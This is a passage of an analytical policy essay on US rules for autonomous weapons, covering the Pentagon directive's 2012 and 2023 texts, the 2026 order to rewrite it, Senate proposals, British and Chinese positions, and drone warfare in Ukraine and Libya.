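The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow their users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and its surroundings. For example, a ship's crew under missile attack faces different decisions from a unit hunting a radar near a road.

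The addition of "planning" in the 2023 rewrite supports the view that appropriate judgement can come before launch. In 2012, senior officials reviewing a new weapon had to check only that its design allowed appropriate judgement. Since 2023, they have had to check that it does so "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The United States similarly said in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that people exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that this does not require manual control.

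Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States has no requirement for a person to be in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite one. Michael Horowitz was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when it issued its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon as maintaining that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

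Horowitz is right about the text if "in the loop" means, as it usually does, that a person approves each engagement. The Pentagon's statement is defensible only if the phrase also covers anyone who launches a weapon and sets its limits. By that standard, every weapon at Level 4 would have a person in the loop, so the phrase would exclude little.

### When a weapon can't keep to its limits

A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The gates and monitors that keep a weapon inside its envelope are ways of meeting this rule.

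The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was looser in some respects and stricter in others.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works this way | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
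| Lost or degraded link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" is small but useful at the edge, because a munition that has lost its link can seek permission without receiving an answer. If its forty minutes run out while it is tracking a truck, the 2023 wording requires it to stop.

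Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, concluded that the new limits prevent the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. This would exclude a Level 5 weapon that has no envelope, and the duty to stop or ask also excludes one that extends its own envelope. The policy therefore caps autonomy at Level 4. However, the directive sets no maximum duration or area, so a month-long search of an entire province would still count as limited if a commander intended it.

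### The missing rule on lost links

The 2012 rule on lost communications, removed in 2023, was the directive's most direct treatment of jamming. Under that rule, if an uncrewed aircraft carrying two missiles lost its link after its operator had selected one radar truck, it could attack that truck but could not select a second one.

Removing the 2012 rule on what a semi-autonomous weapon must do under jamming did not change who decides whether to approve a weapon that breaks it. The rule described the weapons that could skip senior review, and officials could still approve one that did not comply. Under the 2023 text, an aircraft that starts choosing targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so it also has to go through senior review by the same few officials. But without an explicit instruction, designers now have to work out from the definitions what a semi-autonomous weapon must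 do under jamming.

The more important change concerns supervised weapons. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that automatically defended a base or ship could skip senior review only if people were at the place it defended. Scharre notes that those people had physical control and could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text allows the weapon to be somewhere else, with its supervisor connected by a network.

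The trade publication Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails, the remote supervisor can neither see what is happening nor give orders, yet the weapon may still fire. A weapon that skipped senior review because it operated at Level 3 would then be operating at Level 4. Firing without supervision could save a base if an enemy jams its communications just before a missile attack. It could also lead to accidents like those of 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft.

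The directive doesn't require a weapon to stop when it loses its link. A weapon must stop or ask its operator when it can't keep to its constraints, but a working link isn't one of those constraints unless a commander makes it one, by ordering that the weapon engage only while it is receiving acknowledgements from its supervisor. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failures that designers must minimise, but adds that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets.

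### Who has to approve a weapon

The directive requires approval for autonomous weapons, including ones that attack people, but does not ban them. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

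In the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps the weapon within its limits and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before a weapon enters service, they need evidence from realistic tests, a completed legal review, trained operators, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. If engineers modified the radar munition to attack fuel lorries as well, it would probably need a new review.

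Several kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though they still need the ordinary approvals for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

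Applied to particular weapons, the rules give these results.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Munition sent to hit a radar truck that an operator picked from a photograph | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munition that searches the marked square for any radar truck | Autonomous | Yes |
| Warship's anti-missile guns in automatic mode, with a sailor watching | Supervised, defensive | No |
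| The same guns on an uncrewed boat, with a supervisor ashore | Supervised, defensive | No, but the 2012 text required it |
| Aircraft that chooses which radars to jam | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sea mine | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles could be very wide because, unlike the one for crewed vehicles, it is not limited to local defence against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". Kallenborn's example is a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could open fire on them, because a tank counts as equipment even with people inside.

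The review also doesn't apply to laboratory research or field experiments, the stage the most advanced American projects were at in 2023. But the directive's definition of fielding includes operational use of a prototype. A force could therefore test the radar munition on a range without senior approval, but would need that approval to use the same prototype in a war.

### Waivers, and a review that nobody can see

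The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2012, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 text has no such exception, but a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. A waiver can therefore remove the senior officials' check that the legal review took place, but not the requirement for human judgement or the duty to stop or ask.

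The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. This requirement is law and will apply to any directive that replaces the present one. But the committees may not learn of a waiver until a month after it is issued, by which time a munition approved for an emergency may already have struck.

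Outsiders cannot easily judge how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had needed one in seven years, or the deputy secretary had waived it each time. By January 2023, the Pentagon was telling campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

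According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that fits the Pentagon's definition of autonomous, although the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one. The lack of reports is equally consistent with a strict review process and with one that has had few weapons to review.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's name for the defense secretary, 90 days to complete it and required annual reviews because AI is changing quickly. Previously, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel a directive only every ten years, and Horowitz said that schedule explained the timing of the 2023 rewrite.

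Trump did not specify which provisions should change, and the memorandum's aims are in tension. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a shorter review or more exemptions. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor how a system operates and what it does, and to correct it as needed.

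Read literally, the term "controllable" excludes a munition that has lost its link, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The Pentagon could resolve this in at least two ways. It could count corrections made between missions, such as withdrawing a faulty batch or reprogramming the recogniser, in which case Level 4 weapons would qualify as controllable. Or it could require a link during the mission, which would cap autonomy at Level 3. The phrase "as needed" favours the first reading, as does the administration's wish for speed.

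The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to keep its models in its own cloud and run its own filters.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text in mid-August, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued an update since then. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for the command.

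Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, challenged the timetable within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was enough time to work out how the changes might endanger American troops. Most of the letter's six questions are about preventing friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. In one, he asked whether allies receive briefings when autonomous weapons enter or cross their territory, and in another, whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has any staff who work on civilian harm.

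Gallego's most original concern is that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. American forces depend on allies for bases and overflight rights, and an ally might withdraw either after an American weapon killed its citizens. An enemy who knew how the radar munition recognises targets could place a decoy beside a village to draw a strike there. A review of how often a weapon makes mistakes by chance could miss this danger, because the enemy would choose the situations in which the weapon performs worst. Gallego wanted answers from Hegseth by 26 June, but it is unclear whether he received any.

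### Two proposals for better definitions

A Just Security article argues that the directive needs clearer definitions rather than an overhaul, starting with "specific target group". In its example, a reconnaissance aircraft finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at the formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, even inside the original area, because the formation the commander chose no longer exists and a drone may be unable to tell a tank from that formation apart from another of the same model.

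This matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. If "that formation" can mean any tank found nearby when the drones arrive, a weapon could do most of what an autonomous weapon does without being reviewed by the three officials. One solution would be for the selection to expire when the weapon loses track of the target, as in Oktenli's scheme for restoring permissions. The drones would then have to find the original tanks still together or obtain a new decision.

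*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive focuses on the drone or munition when the important choice may come from software elsewhere that combines reports from many sensors and assigns targets to weapons. CSIS would count as an autonomous weapon any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it is software with no weapon of its own.

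The present text already covers part of this. A munition is semi-autonomous only if an operator, meaning a person, has selected its target. If software chose the radar truck and passed its coordinates straight to the munition, the two would arguably form an autonomous weapon. The text leaves a gap when a person clicks "accept" on a long list of targets drawn up by software, because that person has nominally selected each one.

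The CSIS definition doesn't settle that case either, since a person does intervene. CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than its own definition. Software that decides which unit receives ammunition would qualify. If the three officials had to review every such agent, they would have little time left to review the munitions.

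### What the Senate committee wants in law

A directive is only departmental policy, and the Pentagon can replace it whenever it likes. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar rules into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also sets conditions. It would write the existing senior review into law and require weapons to:

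- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses is especially useful for weapons that rarely fire, because they reveal faults before anyone dies. The committee gave the Pentagon's testing office the job of making sure weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

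The effect on Level 4 depends on how lawyers read the first two conditions. If a weapon must allow supervision throughout its mission, a munition that has lost its link is illegal and autonomy stops at Level 3. If a weapon only has to include the means of supervision, a munition launched with a working radio complies even if it is later jammed. A munition built without a radio link would fail on either reading. The second reading fits better with the bill's aim of increasing the number of autonomous weapons, but the difference is important enough that the text should specify which reading applies.

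The draft's one absolute prohibition bars the use of autonomy or AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This caps autonomy at Level 1 or 2 for one kind of weapon and shows that Congress can write a flat ban. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so AI could still help choose targets for nuclear missiles.

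Much of the wording came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Some came from another bill, which Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, wrote with a member of the House. Kelly contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that it would effectively override Trump's memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

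That is only partly true. The amendment would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the 2023 safeguards by rewriting its directive, but it would not require a person to approve each attack, because the directive it would put into law has no such requirement. A commander who sets a munition's limits in advance and answers for the result could claim to hold ultimate responsibility, even with no link to the munition.

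The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it, mainly because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. It is unclear how far the bill has got since June, or whether it still contains the provisions on autonomous weapons.

### Britain and China

British policy also lets the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances. The Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), dates from November 2024 and applies to all of the ministry's AI, from logistics software to weapons. It makes senior officers responsible for the AI's ethical risks. For weapons that select and attack targets, the test is still the "context-appropriate human involvement" that Britain announced in 2022. Neither Britain nor the United States has published a figure for how long a weapon may operate alone.

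China would ban as unacceptable only those autonomous weapons that have all five of the extreme features it listed in 2018. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time.

Once the radar munition loses its link, it fits neither Chinese category. It isn't unacceptable, because it attacks only one kind of target and doesn't expand its own functions, but nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable either. China has not said what should happen to weapons that fall between the two categories, whereas under the American directive the munition could enter service once the officials had approved it twice.

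## The case for more autonomy when links are jammed

If a munition must wait for permission, an enemy can stop it by jamming its link to the operator. A jammer near the target needs far less power than the operator's transmitter. Supporters of more autonomy conclude that a force that requires approval even under jamming lets its enemy decide which of its weapons work. They want governments to permit Level 4 for more kinds of target and in more places.

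Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to restrict autonomous killing, accepts much of this. Its 2026 paper treats severed communications as the strongest operational argument for autonomy, because autonomy can be the difference "between a platform that continues its mission and one that goes inert". But ARI thinks the argument against autonomy rests on the same facts, since a severed link also removes the person who could stop a mistake. By "fully autonomous" it means a weapon that nobody can observe and correct in time, which covers Levels 4 and 5 and any Level 3 weapon that acts too fast for its supervisor to intervene.

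### Hit rates with onboard guidance

The most quoted evidence comes from Ukraine. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80% (reported in Breaking Defense, 2025). At the midpoints of those ranges, it cuts the number of drones used per successful attack from about seven to about 1.3.

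The equipment is a module with a chip, and sometimes a camera, that attaches to an ordinary first-person-view drone, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. The software then flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

Bondar attributes the gain to both less exposure to jamming and less need for a skilled pilot, but the estimate doesn't separate the two. The drones with guidance may also have flown easier or harder missions than the others. Bondar describes the precision as not very high, since units expected a strike within a reasonable radius rather than on a particular part of the target. That may be good enough for hitting a truck in a field, but it is a poor standard when the truck is parked beside a clinic.

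Good figures for 2026 are scarce. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module for about $50 that reportedly raises success by up to four times, which is a best-case figure. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, said drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts the link were increasingly being used, as the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал reported in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

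Armies have also found ways around jamming that leave the choice of target with a person. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't disrupt. Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026) that these now make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth. Russia's Geran attack drones can steer by stored images of the terrain, according to Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes to better satellite guidance.

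Cables are the hardest of these for supporters of a higher cap to argue against. A drone on a cable can stay at Level 2 even in the worst jamming, with an operator watching until impact. But the cable adds weight and can snag or break, and it would be hard to trail one over 30 kilometres of farmland to reach the radar.

### Who chose the target

In most reported cases of drones finishing an attack alone, a person had already picked the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that until recently both sides had used machine vision at scale only in the last stage, to lock onto a target after an operator had chosen it. Such an attack stays at Level 2 after the link fails, so neither the Pentagon's senior review nor the ICRC's proposed treaty would cover it. The jump from 10–20% to 70–80% is the best figure that supporters of a higher cap have, but it mostly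 measures autonomy that hardly anyone wants to forbid.

Locking on in advance works only if the operator sees the target before the link fails. If the jammer beside the radar is as powerful as the operator's transmitter, its noise matches the operator's signal at the halfway point, when the munition is still 15 kilometres from the truck and its camera can't make the truck out. Changing frequency rapidly would extend the link, but one kilometre from the jammer the noise is more than 800 times stronger than the signal. If the operator can't be sure of a link at that range and has no earlier photograph of the truck, the munition has to find the radar itself or fly home. This is the best argument for Level 4, and it gets stronger with distance.

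| Weapon | Who chose the target | Level once nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone with guidance for the last kilometre | An operator, before the link failed | 2 |
| Russian Geran that steers by terrain images to a fixed target | People, before launch | 2 |
| Russian Molniya drone at Zaporizhzhia | People chose the petrol station and software chose the object | 4 |
| Swedish drone reported in September 2026 | Software, using a map that people had drawn | 4, if the map limited where it could attack |
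| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown |

The Swedish case comes from Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

The drone that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Radio silence makes jamming useless and may also help drones avoid detection. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that conventional drone detectors might not give early warning of the new Molniyas.

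"Mass use" may overstate how settled the technology is. Meduza calls the system experimental, and Ukraine says the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia began only in May. Some of the drones failed to explode, and the fatal one hit neither its propane tanks nor anything else of military value. Nobody has published a hit rate for targets the machine chose. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths. The change has still been quick, since Bondar had said in an interview about the CSIS report that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

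### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts put the first autonomous killing six years earlier, in Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on an offensive that the Tripoli government had begun a year before against Khalifa Haftar's forces. In a passage reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel said that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that these weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data connection to an operator.

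The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel described how its users had programmed it but did not say that it attacked anyone while disconnected. The word "or" in the passage makes it unclear which weapon hit whom, and howitzers and long-range missiles were also fired in the battle. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the drone could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". Zachary Kallenborn thought the report strongly implied that it had been. The maker, STM, had advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to targets, including people, but after the report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

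Libya is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons work. The same paragraph of the panel's report has better evidence about jamming, though few people quote it. Haftar's forces also had armed drones and small reconnaissance drones, but a Turkish electronic warfare system called Koral jammed them. His forces lost the use of these drones because they depended on links. It is still unknown whether the other side's drones succeeded because they could operate without links.

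### Older weapons and mass attacks

Navies began letting machines fire automatically decades ago because missiles arrived too fast for people to respond. In some modes, the Phalanx gun, the American navy's Aegis system and the army's Patriot batteries can select and attack incoming targets without a person triggering each shot. The Harpy drone, which Israel developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar that switches on.

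A ship has little time to respond to a low-flying missile because the horizon hides it until it is close. By the radio-horizon rule of thumb, a radar on a 25-metre mast first detects a missile flying 5 metres above the sea at about 30 kilometres. The missile arrives in 99 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 33 seconds at 900. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot could approve nine in the first case and three in the second, even if the interceptors took no time to fly. If an enemy fired ten of the faster missiles at once, the operator could not approve enough shots to stop them all.

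ARI also accepts the need for exceptions. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but would exempt defensive systems that must respond faster. Commanders could also get waivers for particular missions and would have to notify Congress. A munition out of contact would need such a waiver, since no one could communicate a decision to it in those five seconds.

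The case for autonomy is less clear-cut for mass attacks on land. Russia sends hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukraine a day (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*). On 28 August 2026 it launched 96 attack drones, 70% of them jet-powered, and seven small missiles, most of them at Kyiv (Kryzhanivska, 2026, in *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Approving 96 targets at ten seconds each would take one operator 16 minutes, or eight operators two minutes. If the drones arrive over an hour or more, approving the targets takes far less time than finding and intercepting them.

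The need for speed also justifies a different level of autonomy than jamming does. A sailor supervises the ship's guns from inside the ship, over wires that no jammer can reach, so the guns can stay at Level 3. Level 4 becomes relevant when the weapon is away from its supervisor. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that Ukraine has been getting better at intercepting jet-powered drones, but that disruptions to Starlink satellite internet threaten that progress. An interceptor that could pick out an incoming drone and ram it without a link would be a good candidate for Level 4, because its target carries nobody and Ukraine has kept airliners out of its sky since 2022.

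These precedents support the case for more autonomy less than people sometimes claim. In 2021 the ICRC described existing autonomous weapons as mostly attacking military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. ARI adds that the older systems follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas new ones learn from examples and can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Harpy's task is also unusually easy because it attacks powerful radars, which, as Kallenborn remarked, a child walking down the street does not carry.

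### Rivals who may not hold back

Even if two armies would both prefer that neither had weapons that choose their own targets, each has a reason to build them. The weapons give an army an advantage if its opponent abstains, and if the opponent builds them, an army without them will lose once its links are effectively jammed. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that these incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". Supporters of a higher cap on autonomy describe the same incentives but conclude that a country gains nothing by holding back alone.

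An agreement could in principle make both armies better off, but each would need to check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would struggle to check a setting in a drone's software because, in Kallenborn's words, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Blocking the hardware has not worked either. In August Ukrainian intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the module found in the Molniyas, inside a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. According to The Insider, Nvidia says it can't trace modules once resellers have them.

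Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that weapons treaties work only when states share an interest in them and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its usefulness. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely to succeed while widespread jamming makes them so useful.

The argument from rivals is still easy to apply too broadly. It justifies developing and testing a weapon more readily than using one in a town, since a rival's recklessness doesn't release anyone from the duty to spare civilians. That recklessness also doesn't show that the rival has gained much, and Russia's best-documented attack of this kind missed.

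### The Pentagon's new command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the American forces. As Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth took Ukraine's lesson to be the need for a system that adapts quickly, and not the superiority of any one drone. A team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, has a year to set the command up. Vincent obtained their memo of 30 November, which gives these dates:

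- *4 December 2026:* send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics.
- *31 December 2026:* consult Congress about the command's powers, including the power to buy equipment.
- *7 January 2027:* nominate a commander.
- *1 October 2027:* begin operating.

A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

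None of these steps raises the cap on autonomy, which depends on the directive that President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite. The command could still add to the pressure to raise it. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making weapons that cost less than the enemy spends to stop them. A military can buy cheap weapons in large numbers, and a force with thousands of drones may not have enough people to approve their attacks. ARI worries that once the services have bought a weapon and built their plans around it, Congress will find it much harder to require human oversight.

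### A machine against a frightened soldier

Some supporters argue that autonomy would save civilians. A soldier who sees a figure holding something may shoot out of fear. A drone has no life to protect, so its designers can program it to wait before firing. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, described this argument in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. He wrote that proponents think robots should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard". The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a robot within the law of war. Heyns added that if robots could ever follow that law better than people, there might be a duty to use them.

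El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish version of the New York Times article, reports that the ICRC strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involvement, while some experts consider them safer.

The argument is still conditional, because nobody has published a battlefield comparison to confirm it. It also applies poorly to link loss. When the radar munition loses contact, the alternatives are to let the radar go or to attack it with a cruder weapon, not to hand the task to a frightened soldier. Nasu's version suits that choice better. He asks why a weapon that picks out lawful targets, assuming it does so accurately, should count as less humane than long-range artillery that hits everyone in the area.

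### When acting alone is worth the risk

The four arguments can be compared with a little arithmetic. Suppose nobody can reach the weapon before the chance to attack has gone. Let V be the value of a correct attack, C the cost of a wrong one, and p the chance that the target is the right one. On average an attack is worth pV − (1 − p)C. Holding fire is worth nothing, so the weapon should attack only if

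p > C / (V + C)

If a wrong attack does twenty times as much harm as a correct one does good, p must exceed 20/21, or 95.2%. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Situation | C compared with V | Chance of being right must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile heading for a warship, otherwise empty sky | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| Radar truck on an uninhabited island | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| Missile heading for a warship, friendly aircraft nearby | 1 | 50% |
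| Vehicle in a town | 20 | 95.2% |
| Vehicle in a town, with crowded buses on the road | 100 | 99.0% |

At sea, a wrong shot usually wastes some ammunition, while failing to stop a missile may kill a hundred sailors. This balance can change, as the third row shows and as happened in the Patriot accidents of 2003. In the town the balance is reversed, because the radar is worth one munition and a mistake may kill a family.

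The surroundings also change p. Suppose the software flags 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If nine in ten fast objects closing on the ship are missiles, a flagged object is a missile 99.9% of the time. That is far above the 9.1% needed to fire, so the software should fire. If one vehicle in a hundred in the town is a radar truck, a flagged vehicle is the radar only 49% of the time. That is far below the 95.2% needed there, so the same software should hold fire.

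Holding fire isn't always worth nothing. If B is the value of whatever the force would do instead, the condition becomes

p > (C + B) / (V + C)

Suppose C is 20V and the commander would otherwise shell the area, where the expected harm to civilians would exceed the military gain by 3V. B is then −3V and the threshold falls to 81%. This is Nasu's point about artillery, and it is fair if the shelling would really happen. If the commander could instead try again tomorrow with another munition, and that option is worth 0.5V on average, B is 0.5V and the threshold rises to 97.6%. Anyone who wants approval for an autonomous attack therefore has a reason to describe the alternative as worse than it is.

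### Why jamming supports Level 4 and no higher

An envelope carried on board the munition still works when jamming cuts off approval and supervision, so jamming is no reason to do without one. Nor is the need for speed, since a computer can check almost instantly whether a target is inside the square. The arithmetic also only works for conditions that someone has thought about. A commander can roughly estimate V, C and p for a radar truck on this farmland tonight, but those estimates no longer apply if the munition moves to the next valley, where the road may run through a market.

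A supporter of Level 5 could answer that an enemy will learn the limits and hide outside them. A crew who guess that the munition has forty minutes can switch off their radar, drive away and wait. But Level 4 still lets a commander keep the limits secret, or write a second square into the orders in case the first is empty.

The hardest case is an underwater vehicle out of contact for a month, because the war may end before it surfaces. Letting the vehicle change its own limits would not help, since it can't receive news of the ceasefire. Its orders therefore still need an early expiry date.

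## Does a limit set in advance count as human judgement?

People set limits such as an expiry time, a marked square or a maximum of one attack before they know what the weapon will hit. Those who would cap autonomy at Level 2 see setting these limits as preparation for a judgement that must still follow, while those who accept Level 4 see it as the judgement itself. The question does not arise for full autonomy (Level 5), because a weapon without an envelope has no advance limits.

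"Human judgement" covers several legal tasks, and a limit that performs one of them well may do nothing for another.

### What each limit can and can't do

| Part of the envelope | Legal duty it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Distinction, if the target is military by nature | Who is standing next to the target |
| Area | Distinction and precautions, by leaving out lookalikes and known schools or hospitals | Who moves into the area after launch |
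| Duration | All three duties, by limiting how far the facts can change | Any change within the period |
| Number of attacks | Proportionality, by limiting the total harm | Whether each single attack is proportionate |
| Conditions, such as no other vehicle within 50 metres | Precautions, by calling off an attack when no person can | Anything the sensors miss |

Of the limits set in advance, a limit on target type helps most in distinguishing military targets from civilian ones, but only for some targets. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, which is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, with one that hunts utility trucks taken over by soldiers, which may hit civilians fleeing in the same model of truck. A weapon limited to radar trucks avoids this problem.

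A limit on the number of attacks helps because one attack can change the value of the next. Destroying one radar may open a safe path for aircraft, which makes a second, identical radar worth much less. Civilian harm that was acceptable for the first could then be excessive for the second. A commander who allows only one attack doesn't have to predict this change.

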